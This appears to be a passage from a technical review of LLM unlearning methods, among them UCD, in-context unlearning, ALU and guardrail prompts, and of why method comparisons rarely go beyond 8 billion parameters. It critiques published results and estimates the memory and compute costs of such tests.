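Suriyakumar and colleagues designed UCD for models on which these methods are too expensive to run. It takes a small pretrained model and makes two fine-tuned copies, one trained on the forget set and the other on the retain set. Whenever the large model is about to choose a token, UCD compares the two copies and lowers the large model's score for tokens that the forget copy prefers:

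$$\log P_{new}(y|x) = \log P(y|x) - \alpha\big[\log A_f(y|x) - \log A_r(y|x)\big]$$

$P$ is the large starting model, $A_f$ the forget copy, $A_r$ the retain copy, and $\alpha$ the strength of the correction. UCD multiplies each token's probability under $P$ by $(A_r/A_f)^{\alpha}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

One TOFU question asks for the name of an author born in Baku in 1970. The starting model answers Elvin Mammadov, while the retrained model makes up the name Leyla Qasimova. Suppose only three first names are possible, with these invented probabilities.

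| First name | Large model | Forget copy | Retain copy | UCD, $\alpha = 1$ | UCD, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elvin | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Leyla | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Rashad | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

For Elvin, with $\alpha = 1$, the calculation is $0.90 \times 0.05/0.80 \approx 0.056$. The other two names come to 0.36 and 0.14, and dividing all three by their sum gives the fifth column. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the model still gives the forgotten name most of the time.

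Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that UCD can reproduce the retrained model exactly if, for every token, the difference between the two copies is a fixed multiple $m$ of the difference between the large starting model and its retrained version. This requires setting $\alpha = 1/m$. For example, if training on the forget set raised an answer's log-probability by 6 in the large model and by 3 in the small one, $m$ would be 0.5 and $\alpha$ would have to be 2.

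The team tried values of $\alpha$ only up to 1. The best value was 0.5 or 1 on TOFU and 1 on MUSE, so the ideal value for MUSE may be above 1. The Qwen2.5 experiments showed that larger models memorize more firmly, so the right $\alpha$ might rise as the gap between the large model and its helpers widens.

The choice of $\alpha$ also affects some scores much more than others. On MUSE, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 cut verbatim recall from 53.3 to 26.9, fairly close to the retrained model's 21.0, but left the privacy score at −99.9. A privacy score of −100 means that an outsider can detect the forget set almost perfectly, and 0 matches the retrained model. Only $\alpha = 1$ brought the score near zero, at 9.6.

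### UCD on Llama-2-70B

At 70 billion parameters, the team used Llama-2-13B for the two helpers and unlearned 10 per cent of the TOFU authors. UCD came close to the retrained model on forgetting. Its utility was about 62 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for the retrained model.

Suriyakumar and colleagues don't explicitly state the retrained model's size, but it was most likely 70 billion parameters. They present the comparison as one on Llama-2-70B. They also had the hardware for it, because their machine could run GA at this size, and GA needs about as much memory as fine-tuning on the retain set.

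A utility of 45 per cent is surprisingly low for such a model. Other teams' Llama-2 7B starting models scored about 62 or 63 per cent on TOFU, and retraining should lower utility only slightly, since the training data still includes all the retain authors. The team's retrained model may not have learned those authors well. At 13 billion parameters, the model that the team lists as the baseline has a ROUGE-L of 0.40 on the forget set, as one would expect of a retrained model, but only 0.41 on the retain set. If that baseline is the retrained model, it had hardly learned the retain authors.

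Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute UCD's higher utility to contrastive decoding, which earlier work found to improve text quality. A poorly trained reference model seems a simpler explanation. UCD starts with a large model trained on the retain authors and corrects it with a helper model also trained on them, so it could easily beat a reference model that had barely learned them. The result shows that UCD can run on a 70-billion-parameter model and suppress the forgotten answers, but it is poor evidence that UCD works better than retraining.

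It also doesn't show that UCD beats weight-changing methods at this size. GradDiff and NPO ran out of memory on the team's eight-GPU machine. GA fit in memory, but the team discusses no score for it, and one weight-changing method would not be enough for a ranking anyway.

UCD can still depend on which unlearning method works best at a smaller size. Where no clean helper exists, UCD substitutes a model that has been through ordinary unlearning. This worked only if the substitute was reasonably good, and substitutes made with GA and GradDiff gave no meaningful improvement. On MUSE, a substitute made with NPO and a retain term lowered the score on retain questions from 34.3 to 28.1 and the score on forget questions only from 28.8 to 25.5. A gentler version of UCD, which lowers token scores but never raises them, gave 39.3 on retain questions and 36.1 on forget questions, both closer to the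 retrained model. For a very large model, the best weight-changing method at the helper's size may therefore matter more than the best one at the model's own size.

### In-context unlearning on Bloom

Other methods work through the prompt, so they need no access to the model's scores. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2024), in *In-Context Unlearning*, fine-tuned models from the open Bloom family to classify film reviews as positive or negative. To unlearn a review, they put it at the start of the prompt with the wrong label, followed by up to six other reviews with correct labels, and then the review to be classified. The wrong label makes the model less confident about the unlearned review, and the correct labels limit the damage to its other answers.

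Forgetting was measured with a membership inference attack allowed a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, so random guessing would detect 1 per cent of the unlearned reviews. With 10 reviews to forget, the improvement over no unlearning was 41.67 per cent at 560 million parameters, 43.33 at 1.1 billion, 51.42 at 3 billion and 54.05 at 7.1 billion. Accuracy on new reviews also rose, from 86.1 per cent at 560 million parameters to 89 per cent at 3 billion.

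The percentages may rise with model size only because larger models memorize more before unlearning, not because they forget better. The improvement seems to be the percentage drop in the attack's success, so it also depends on how well the attack worked beforehand. If in-context unlearning left the attack catching 1.7 per cent of the reviews at every model size, starting values of 3.0, 3.5 and 3.7 per cent would give improvements of 43.3, 51.4 and 54.1 per cent, almost exactly the published figures for the three larger models.

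Pawelczyk and colleagues compared their method with GA mainly at 1.1 billion parameters, where their method resisted the attack better in 14 of 16 cases. GA kept higher accuracy when there were few reviews to forget but lost much of that accuracy when there were 20. These results don't show how the two would compare on a larger model.

### A classifier in front of models up to 236 billion parameters

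In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put a separate classifier in front of the model. If the classifier flags a prompt as related to the forget set, the method corrupts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. Other prompts pass through unchanged. They report that this works on models from 0.5 to 236 billion parameters with little side effect.

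That is by far the widest range of sizes in this literature, but the method's design makes the consistent results less surprising. The same classifier can be placed in front of any model, and its mistakes don't depend on the model's size. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether knowledge becomes harder to remove from the weights as models grow.

### Four agents on models up to 72 billion parameters

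Sanyal and Mandal's method, ALU, edits the answer after the model has written it. It uses language models in four roles, called agents. The first answers the question normally. The second checks that answer for anything on a list of forbidden subjects and writes five versions meant to leave it out. The third rates each version from 1 to 5, and the fourth combines the best ones, or refuses to answer if their average rating is below 4. For example, when a user asks how Viktor Krum enjoyed the Yule Ball in the Harry Potter novels, ALU describes his evening but leaves out his date, Hermione Granger, who is on the list.

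ALU was tested on 31 models and compared with in-context unlearning and a guardrail prompt, which tells the model to answer as if it had never heard of the subject. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on TOFU, first for the forget set and then for the retain set.

| Model | In-context unlearning | Guardrail prompt | ALU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.514, 0.455 | 0.409, 0.492 | 0.115, 0.697 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.484, 0.590 | 0.344, 0.698 | 0.144, 0.773 |
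| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.478, 0.492 | 0.263, 0.562 | 0.057, 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.474, 0.709 | 0.291, 0.675 | 0.018, 0.785 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.504, 0.548 | 0.325, 0.655 | 0.100, 0.760 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.360, 0.760 | 0.200, 0.850 | 0.050, 0.870 |

The three methods rank in the same order for forgetting on all six models. Their order for retention changes once, when in-context unlearning overtakes the guardrail prompt on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The comparison extends to 70 billion parameters, but none of the methods changes the models' weights. The exact values deserve some caution, because the paper's results for the two smallest Qwen models include a ROUGE score of 1.014 and a cosine similarity of 1.006, and neither measure can exceed 1.

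Sanyal and Mandal compared ALU with weight-changing methods such as GA and NPO only on models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, not on the 32-billion version of Qwen2.5. On Qwen2.5-14B, GA and NPO removed knowledge less effectively when the number of people to forget rose from 20 to 100, while ALU's performance hardly changed.

### Do prompt methods gain from size?

These methods may improve as models grow, because a guardrail prompt only works if the model interprets the instruction correctly and applies it to the right questions, and larger models usually follow instructions better. ALU needs a model that can detect indirect references to a forbidden subject without flagging unrelated text. When Sanyal and Mandal gave it 75 forbidden subjects and asked 100 unrelated questions, the 3-billion-parameter model wrongly withheld information in seven answers, and the larger models had no significant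 problem.

The TOFU results mostly fit this expectation, but the results on WMDP's multiple-choice questions go against it, because the guardrail prompt became less effective as models grew. On Qwen1.5, the prompt lowered biosecurity accuracy from 62.2 to 27.2 per cent at 7 billion parameters, from 69.0 to 29.4 at 14 billion, from 76.3 to 52.8 at 32 billion, and from 77.4 to 76.0 at 72 billion. It removed 94 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but 3 per cent of the 72-billion-parameter model's. On Llama-3, it removed 37 per cent of this above-chance accuracy at 8 billion parameters and 4 per cent at 70 billion.

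The guardrail prompt failed on all five models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, lowering biosecurity accuracy by at most 3.1 points. Sanyal and Mandal describe guardrail prompts as particularly weak on smaller models, which holds for some of the smallest, such as the 2-billion Gemma models. On Llama-3, free-text answers to WMDP questions showed slightly more forgetting at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, so the effect of size depends on the type of question. Perhaps a large model follows the instruction when it writes a full answer but still picks the right letter on multiple-choice questions.

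ALU scores close to 25 per cent on WMDP at every size, but only because of a special rule for multiple-choice tests. When the second agent detects a forbidden subject, another agent picks an answer at random. The score therefore measures how often ALU recognizes the subject, not what the model knows. Sanyal and Mandal compare it with RMU's 29.7 per cent on Llama-3 8B, although RMU's score comes from an altered model and ALU's from a detector.

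ALU's results also don't isolate the effect of model size, because OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is much more capable than most of the models tested, rates the answers in every case. A 2-billion-parameter model running ALU gets the same help from GPT-4o as a 72-billion-parameter one, which should narrow the gap between them.

### What stays in the weights

None of these methods removes anything from the large model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without the special prompt, classifier, agents or helpers, and it will answer like the starting model. A relearning test would be pointless because the model hasn't lost any knowledge. ALU first writes out the answer it is meant to withhold. UCD requires its operator to keep a small model trained on the forget set, which seems poorly suited to requests to delete personal data.

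Sanyal and Mandal accept that the knowledge remains in the model but argue that unlearning succeeds if no forbidden information reaches the user and the model otherwise works as before. That standard is reasonable for a company that hosts its own model and shows users only the final answers, but it fails if the weights are public or might be stolen. Pawelczyk and colleagues more modestly present in-context unlearning as a temporary patch until the developer can update or retrain the model.

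The text-only comparisons from 13 billion parameters upwards cover the following methods.

| Model | Methods with results | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | GA, GradDiff, NPO with and without a retain term, UCD | Suriyakumar and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GA, NPO, ALU, in-context unlearning, guardrail prompt and others | Sanyal and Mandal |
| Yi-34B | CUT | Li and colleagues |
| Yi-34B-Chat | RMU, UUE | *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* |
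| Several models, 27B to 72B | ALU, in-context unlearning, guardrail prompt | Sanyal and Mandal |
| Llama-2-70B | UCD | Suriyakumar and colleagues |

The tests above 14 billion parameters leave out GA, GradDiff and NPO, and instead use methods that don't change the model's weights. UCD or ALU does best on the largest models, but without a comparison at those sizes, this doesn't show that such methods overtake GA, GradDiff and NPO as models grow.

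Mixing the two groups can also make a ranking look more stable than it is. Between Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion parameters, the four methods' rankings for forgetting popular facts had three concordant pairs and three discordant pairs, so $\tau$ was 0. Adding two prompt methods that came first and second at both sizes would add nine concordant pairs and raise $\tau$ to $(12-3)/15 = 0.6$, although the order of the original four would be no more stable.

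Ranking methods that change the weights together with methods that don't can also create an apparent reversal where none exists. If ALU, which leaves the weights unchanged, ranks above four weight-changing methods when users see only the answers, it drops to last once an attacker has the weights. That reverses four of the ten pairs and lowers $\tau$ between the two rankings to 0.2, even if the other four methods keep the same order. A comparison across sizes should therefore calculate $\tau$ separately for the two kinds of method.

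## Why most comparisons stop near 8 billion parameters

Qiu and colleagues write in their October 2025 survey that unlearning experiments are largely limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they question whether the methods will work on larger ones. Five comparison papers from 2025 or later fit that description. Four were discussed earlier. The fifth, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026), tests whether forgotten answers return in conversation. The table lists only models on which a paper scored at least two methods that change the weights.

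| Source | Models | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishna and colleagues | OLMo 1B and 7B | 7B |
| Pan and Wang | Zephyr-7B, Llama-3 8B | 8B |
| Borisiuk and colleagues | Llama 3 1B, 3B and 8B, Gemma 7B | 8B |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | 13B |
| Fan, Wang and colleagues | Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5-14B | 14B |

The five papers tested 11 models, counting a model once for each paper that used it. The median size is 7 billion parameters. Nine of the models have 8 billion or fewer, and none has more than 14 billion. Five papers are too few to estimate what share of the models tested across the field are this small, and some tests use larger ones, such as the comparison of RMU and UUE on a 34-billion-parameter model.

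Comparisons also cover fewer methods on larger models. Fan, Wang and colleagues ran 12 methods on Llama-3 8B but only NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B. On the larger model, the two methods left similar accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions (0.36 for NPO and 0.32 for RMU) and similar MMLU scores (0.72 and 0.76). But RMU scored 0.90 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics with written answers, and NPO scored zero. RMU also kept more general ability than NPO on Llama-3 8B, but results for two methods on two models from different families are weak evidence that the ranking holds across sizes.

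Conversation tests like Pan and Wang's might well give different results on larger models, which may make better use of corrections. When a model answered a biosecurity question wrongly, they told it so and removed that answer from the four options. Llama-3 8B then picked the right answer 60 per cent of the time after unlearning with NPO and 37 per cent after RMU, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Pan and Wang list testing only two mid-sized models as a limitation of their study.

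### Memory for full fine-tuning

Training takes much more memory than running a model. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every parameter. A common setup uses 2 bytes for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 4 for each average, for a total of 16 bytes. NPO also compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version, which adds 2 bytes per parameter. The table gives the memory in gigabytes, excluding the activations that training also has to store. Its last column is for LoRA with rank 32 on every weight matrix in the model's layers.

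| Parameters | Full fine-tuning | With NPO's frozen copy | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16 | 18 | 2.4 |
| 8 billion | 128 | 144 | 17 |
| 13 billion | 208 | 234 | 28 |
| 70 billion | 1,120 | 1,260 | 147 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues had one machine with eight H200 GPUs, each with 141 GB of memory, or 1,128 GB in total. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model would leave 8 GB for activations. NPO also needs a frozen copy of the model, which would put it 132 GB over the total. These estimates roughly match their report that GA fit on the machine while GradDiff and NPO ran out of memory. GradDiff needs no frozen copy, but it processes retain examples as well as forget examples, and there was hardly any room for the extra activations.

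Memory limits don't explain why the comparison of existing methods stopped at 13 billion parameters, since NPO needs about 234 GB at that size, a fifth of the machine's memory. Part of the reason may be the choice of model family. Meta released Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3's text models likewise jump from 8 to 70 billion. Qwen2.5 has a 32-billion version, and NPO on that would need about 576 GB, half of the machine's memory.

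The figure of 16 bytes per parameter isn't fixed either. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, the existing methods needed at least two A100 GPUs for the 13-billion-parameter model. Two A100s hold at most 160 GB, or about 12 bytes per parameter. If two were enough, the team must have used a setup that needs less memory or moved some data to the computer's ordinary memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 840 GB, leaving room on the eight H200s for NPO's frozen copy.

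A setup that uses less memory might also explain why comparisons usually stop at 8 billion parameters rather than 14 billion. If the weights, gradients and both optimizer averages take 2 bytes each, training needs 8 bytes per parameter. An 8-billion model then takes 64 GB and fits on a single 80 GB GPU, while a 13-billion model takes 104 GB and needs two.

### What LoRA saves

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call full fine-tuning "prohibitively expensive" for modern language models and point to LoRA as the alternative. LoRA freezes the original weights, which then need no gradients or running averages, and trains only the matrices it adds. At rank 32, the setting Borisiuk and colleagues used, the added matrices for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model have about 0.41 billion parameters. They take about 7 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, and the frozen weights take 140 GB.

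LoRA also makes NPO's second copy of the model unnecessary, because switching off the added matrices gives back the starting model. Ramakrishna and colleagues describe how the Atyaephyra team obtained its reference probabilities this way in the SemEval competition. If the starting model was itself prepared with LoRA, those earlier matrices have to be merged into the weights before unlearning begins. Otherwise, switching off the matrices would give the original pretrained model.

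Even without LoRA, NPO doesn't need to keep a copy of the starting model. The only number its formula uses from that model is the probability of each forget answer. Since the starting model never changes, one can calculate these probabilities once and store them. Forgetting 10 per cent of TOFU's authors then requires storing 400 numbers instead of a 140 GB copy.

RMU needs little memory because it normally trains only three layers. Fully training three of the 80 layers in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes roughly 180 GB, including a copy of those layers' original weights. Memory was therefore never a strong reason to leave RMU out of tests at this size.

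Several teams could have fit a much larger model in GPU memory than the ones they tested. The SemEval organizers ran submissions on eight 40 GB A100s (320 GB in total), and Fan, Wang and colleagues used eight 48 GB RTX A6000s (384 GB). A 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA would probably fit on either machine. Borisiuk and colleagues used LoRA throughout but tested no model above 8 billion parameters. A single A100 can't hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter, but a 14-billion-parameter model takes less than half of an 80 GB card.

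LoRA may itself affect which method works best, so a comparison across sizes should use it at every size or at none. The same applies to storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 16, another way to save memory. Fan, Wang and colleagues compressed unlearned models to 4 bits after training and tested them on MUSE's Harry Potter task. At full precision, NPO scored lower than RMU on forget-set questions, 2.10 compared with 24.44. At 4 bits, NPO's score rose to 30.30 and RMU's fell to 8.16, so the order reversed with no change in size. RMU's score on retain questions also fell, from 59.55 to 25.84, which suggests that compression had damaged the model more generally. A team that tested a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 could easily mistake an effect of compression for an effect of size.

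### Tuning and evaluation

Even when a large model fits in memory, a fair comparison of methods needs many runs. *OpenUnlearning* tests 27 combinations of settings to find the best ones for RMU on the 1-billion-parameter Llama. The same search on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 70 times as much computation, and the other methods need searches too. Glarou and Jaggi's results for RMU suggest that a team can't avoid the larger search by reusing the small model's settings.

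Evaluation can take longer than unlearning. In each 12-hour cycle of the UNLamb experiments on an A100, Borisiuk and colleagues spent 1 hour 10 minutes fine-tuning the starting model, about an hour and a half unlearning with all four methods, and about nine hours on ROUGE evaluation, which requires the model to generate answers to thousands of questions one token at a time.

Testing robustness requires further training. Fan, Wang and colleagues ran each unlearning method for 125 steps of 4 examples, or 500 examples in total. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on three unrelated datasets, for 250 steps of 32 examples per dataset, and separately on the forget set for 100 steps of 4. Testing each model therefore used 24,400 training examples, compared with 500 for unlearning.

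However, much of the evaluation could be avoided by sampling. A random sample of 1,000 questions from UNLamb's retain set, about a ninth of the total, would give a score with a standard error of at most 0.016. The gaps in retention were many times larger than that, so the reversal between NPO and RMU on popular facts would still have been clear.

Each size also needs its own retrained model, but on TOFU that takes only one more fine-tuning run, which is a weak reason to stop at 8 billion parameters.

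### Shared models and shared code

Researchers can also compare results more easily if they choose models that others have already used. A team testing a new method on Llama-3 8B can compare its results with many published ones, but a team using a 32-billion-parameter model would find almost no published results and would have to run all the rival methods itself. Borisiuk and colleagues say they chose Llama 3 because earlier work had mostly tested its models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that unlearning worked well on them. Pan and Wang chose their two models partly because safety researchers use them widely.

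Benchmarks strengthen this habit when they supply models already trained on the forget set. The SemEval organizers released fine-tuned OLMo models at 1 and 7 billion parameters, so testing another size requires preparing a new starting model and rerunning the earlier methods on it. MUSE's Harry Potter task is even harder to extend. Suriyakumar and colleagues left it out because they had no Llama 2 model trained without the books, and making one would have meant pretraining from scratch.

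Two teams used the same 7-billion-parameter model on the Harry Potter task and reached opposite conclusions about NPO and SimNPO. If published scores differ that much on one model, researchers have to rerun the rival methods for a careful comparison anyway, so they gain less from choosing a familiar model over a new size with no published scores.

The SemEval competition capped models at 7 billion parameters because participants had limited compute. Ramakrishna and colleagues report that several teams had no access to a machine with more than one GPU. The organizers had to modify almost all of the submitted code by hand to run it on their multi-GPU machine, so moving from one GPU to several takes researchers' time as well as hardware. For larger models, the organizers suggest inviting a smaller group of teams to work on specialized platforms.

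### The cost of including a 70-billion model

A minimal comparison could test GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, each with a retain term, on Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The forget set would be UNLamb's 1,160 rarest facts. The pretrained 8-billion model knew almost none of them, so fine-tuning it on everything else gives a reasonable retrained model. The 70-billion model may know more, so researchers should first test both models and drop any facts that either already knows.

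Both starting models would train until they reach the same score on the forget set, perhaps 0.97, which the 8-billion model reached in the original study. The first three methods would use LoRA at both sizes, and RMU would train its usual three layers. Each method would get nine tuning runs per size, one for each combination of three learning rates and three values of one other hyperparameter. The best combination would be the one that preserves the most performance on the retain set once the model has forgotten as much as the retrained model. The final results would come from running that combination with three new seeds, and each final model would then get one relearning run.

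The timings from Borisiuk and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the computing time. Their four methods took an hour and a half, or about 22 minutes per unlearning run. If the nine hours of scoring covered about 10,400 questions for each method, 1,000 questions take about 13 minutes. The estimate assumes that these times apply to the 8-billion model and grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so each step takes 8.75 times as long at 70 billion. It also assumes that a relearning run takes as long as an unlearning run.

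| Work at each size | GPU-hours, 8B | GPU-hours, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting and retrained models | 2 | 20 |
| 36 tuning runs | 14 | 118 |
| 12 final runs | 5 | 39 |
| 12 relearning runs | 5 | 39 |
| Scoring 155,000 answers | 33 | 292 |
| Total, added before rounding | 58 | 510 |

The 155,000 answers include answers to 500 questions at each of three points in every tuning run and to 2,000 questions at each of three points in every final run. The rest are for the starting, retrained and relearned models and for a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions.

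The total is about 570 hours on an A100, or about 1,100 dollars at an assumed rental price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour. Four A100s with 80 GB each would have enough memory for the 70-billion-parameter model and would finish its share of the work in a little over five days.

The estimate could easily be several times too low. Qiu and colleagues warn that run times from different computing environments are hard to compare, and splitting a model across GPUs wastes some of their speed. If the original timings were for a smaller Llama, the 70-billion model would also take longer than the table indicates. But even at five times the estimate, the comparison would cost less than $6,000, not counting the researchers' time.

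This design would show whether the ranking changes between two sizes of one family. Adding Qwen2.5 at 7 and 72 billion parameters would roughly double the cost and show whether any change also appears in a second family. If the budget is smaller, dropping one of the four methods would be better than skipping the tuning at 70 billion parameters.
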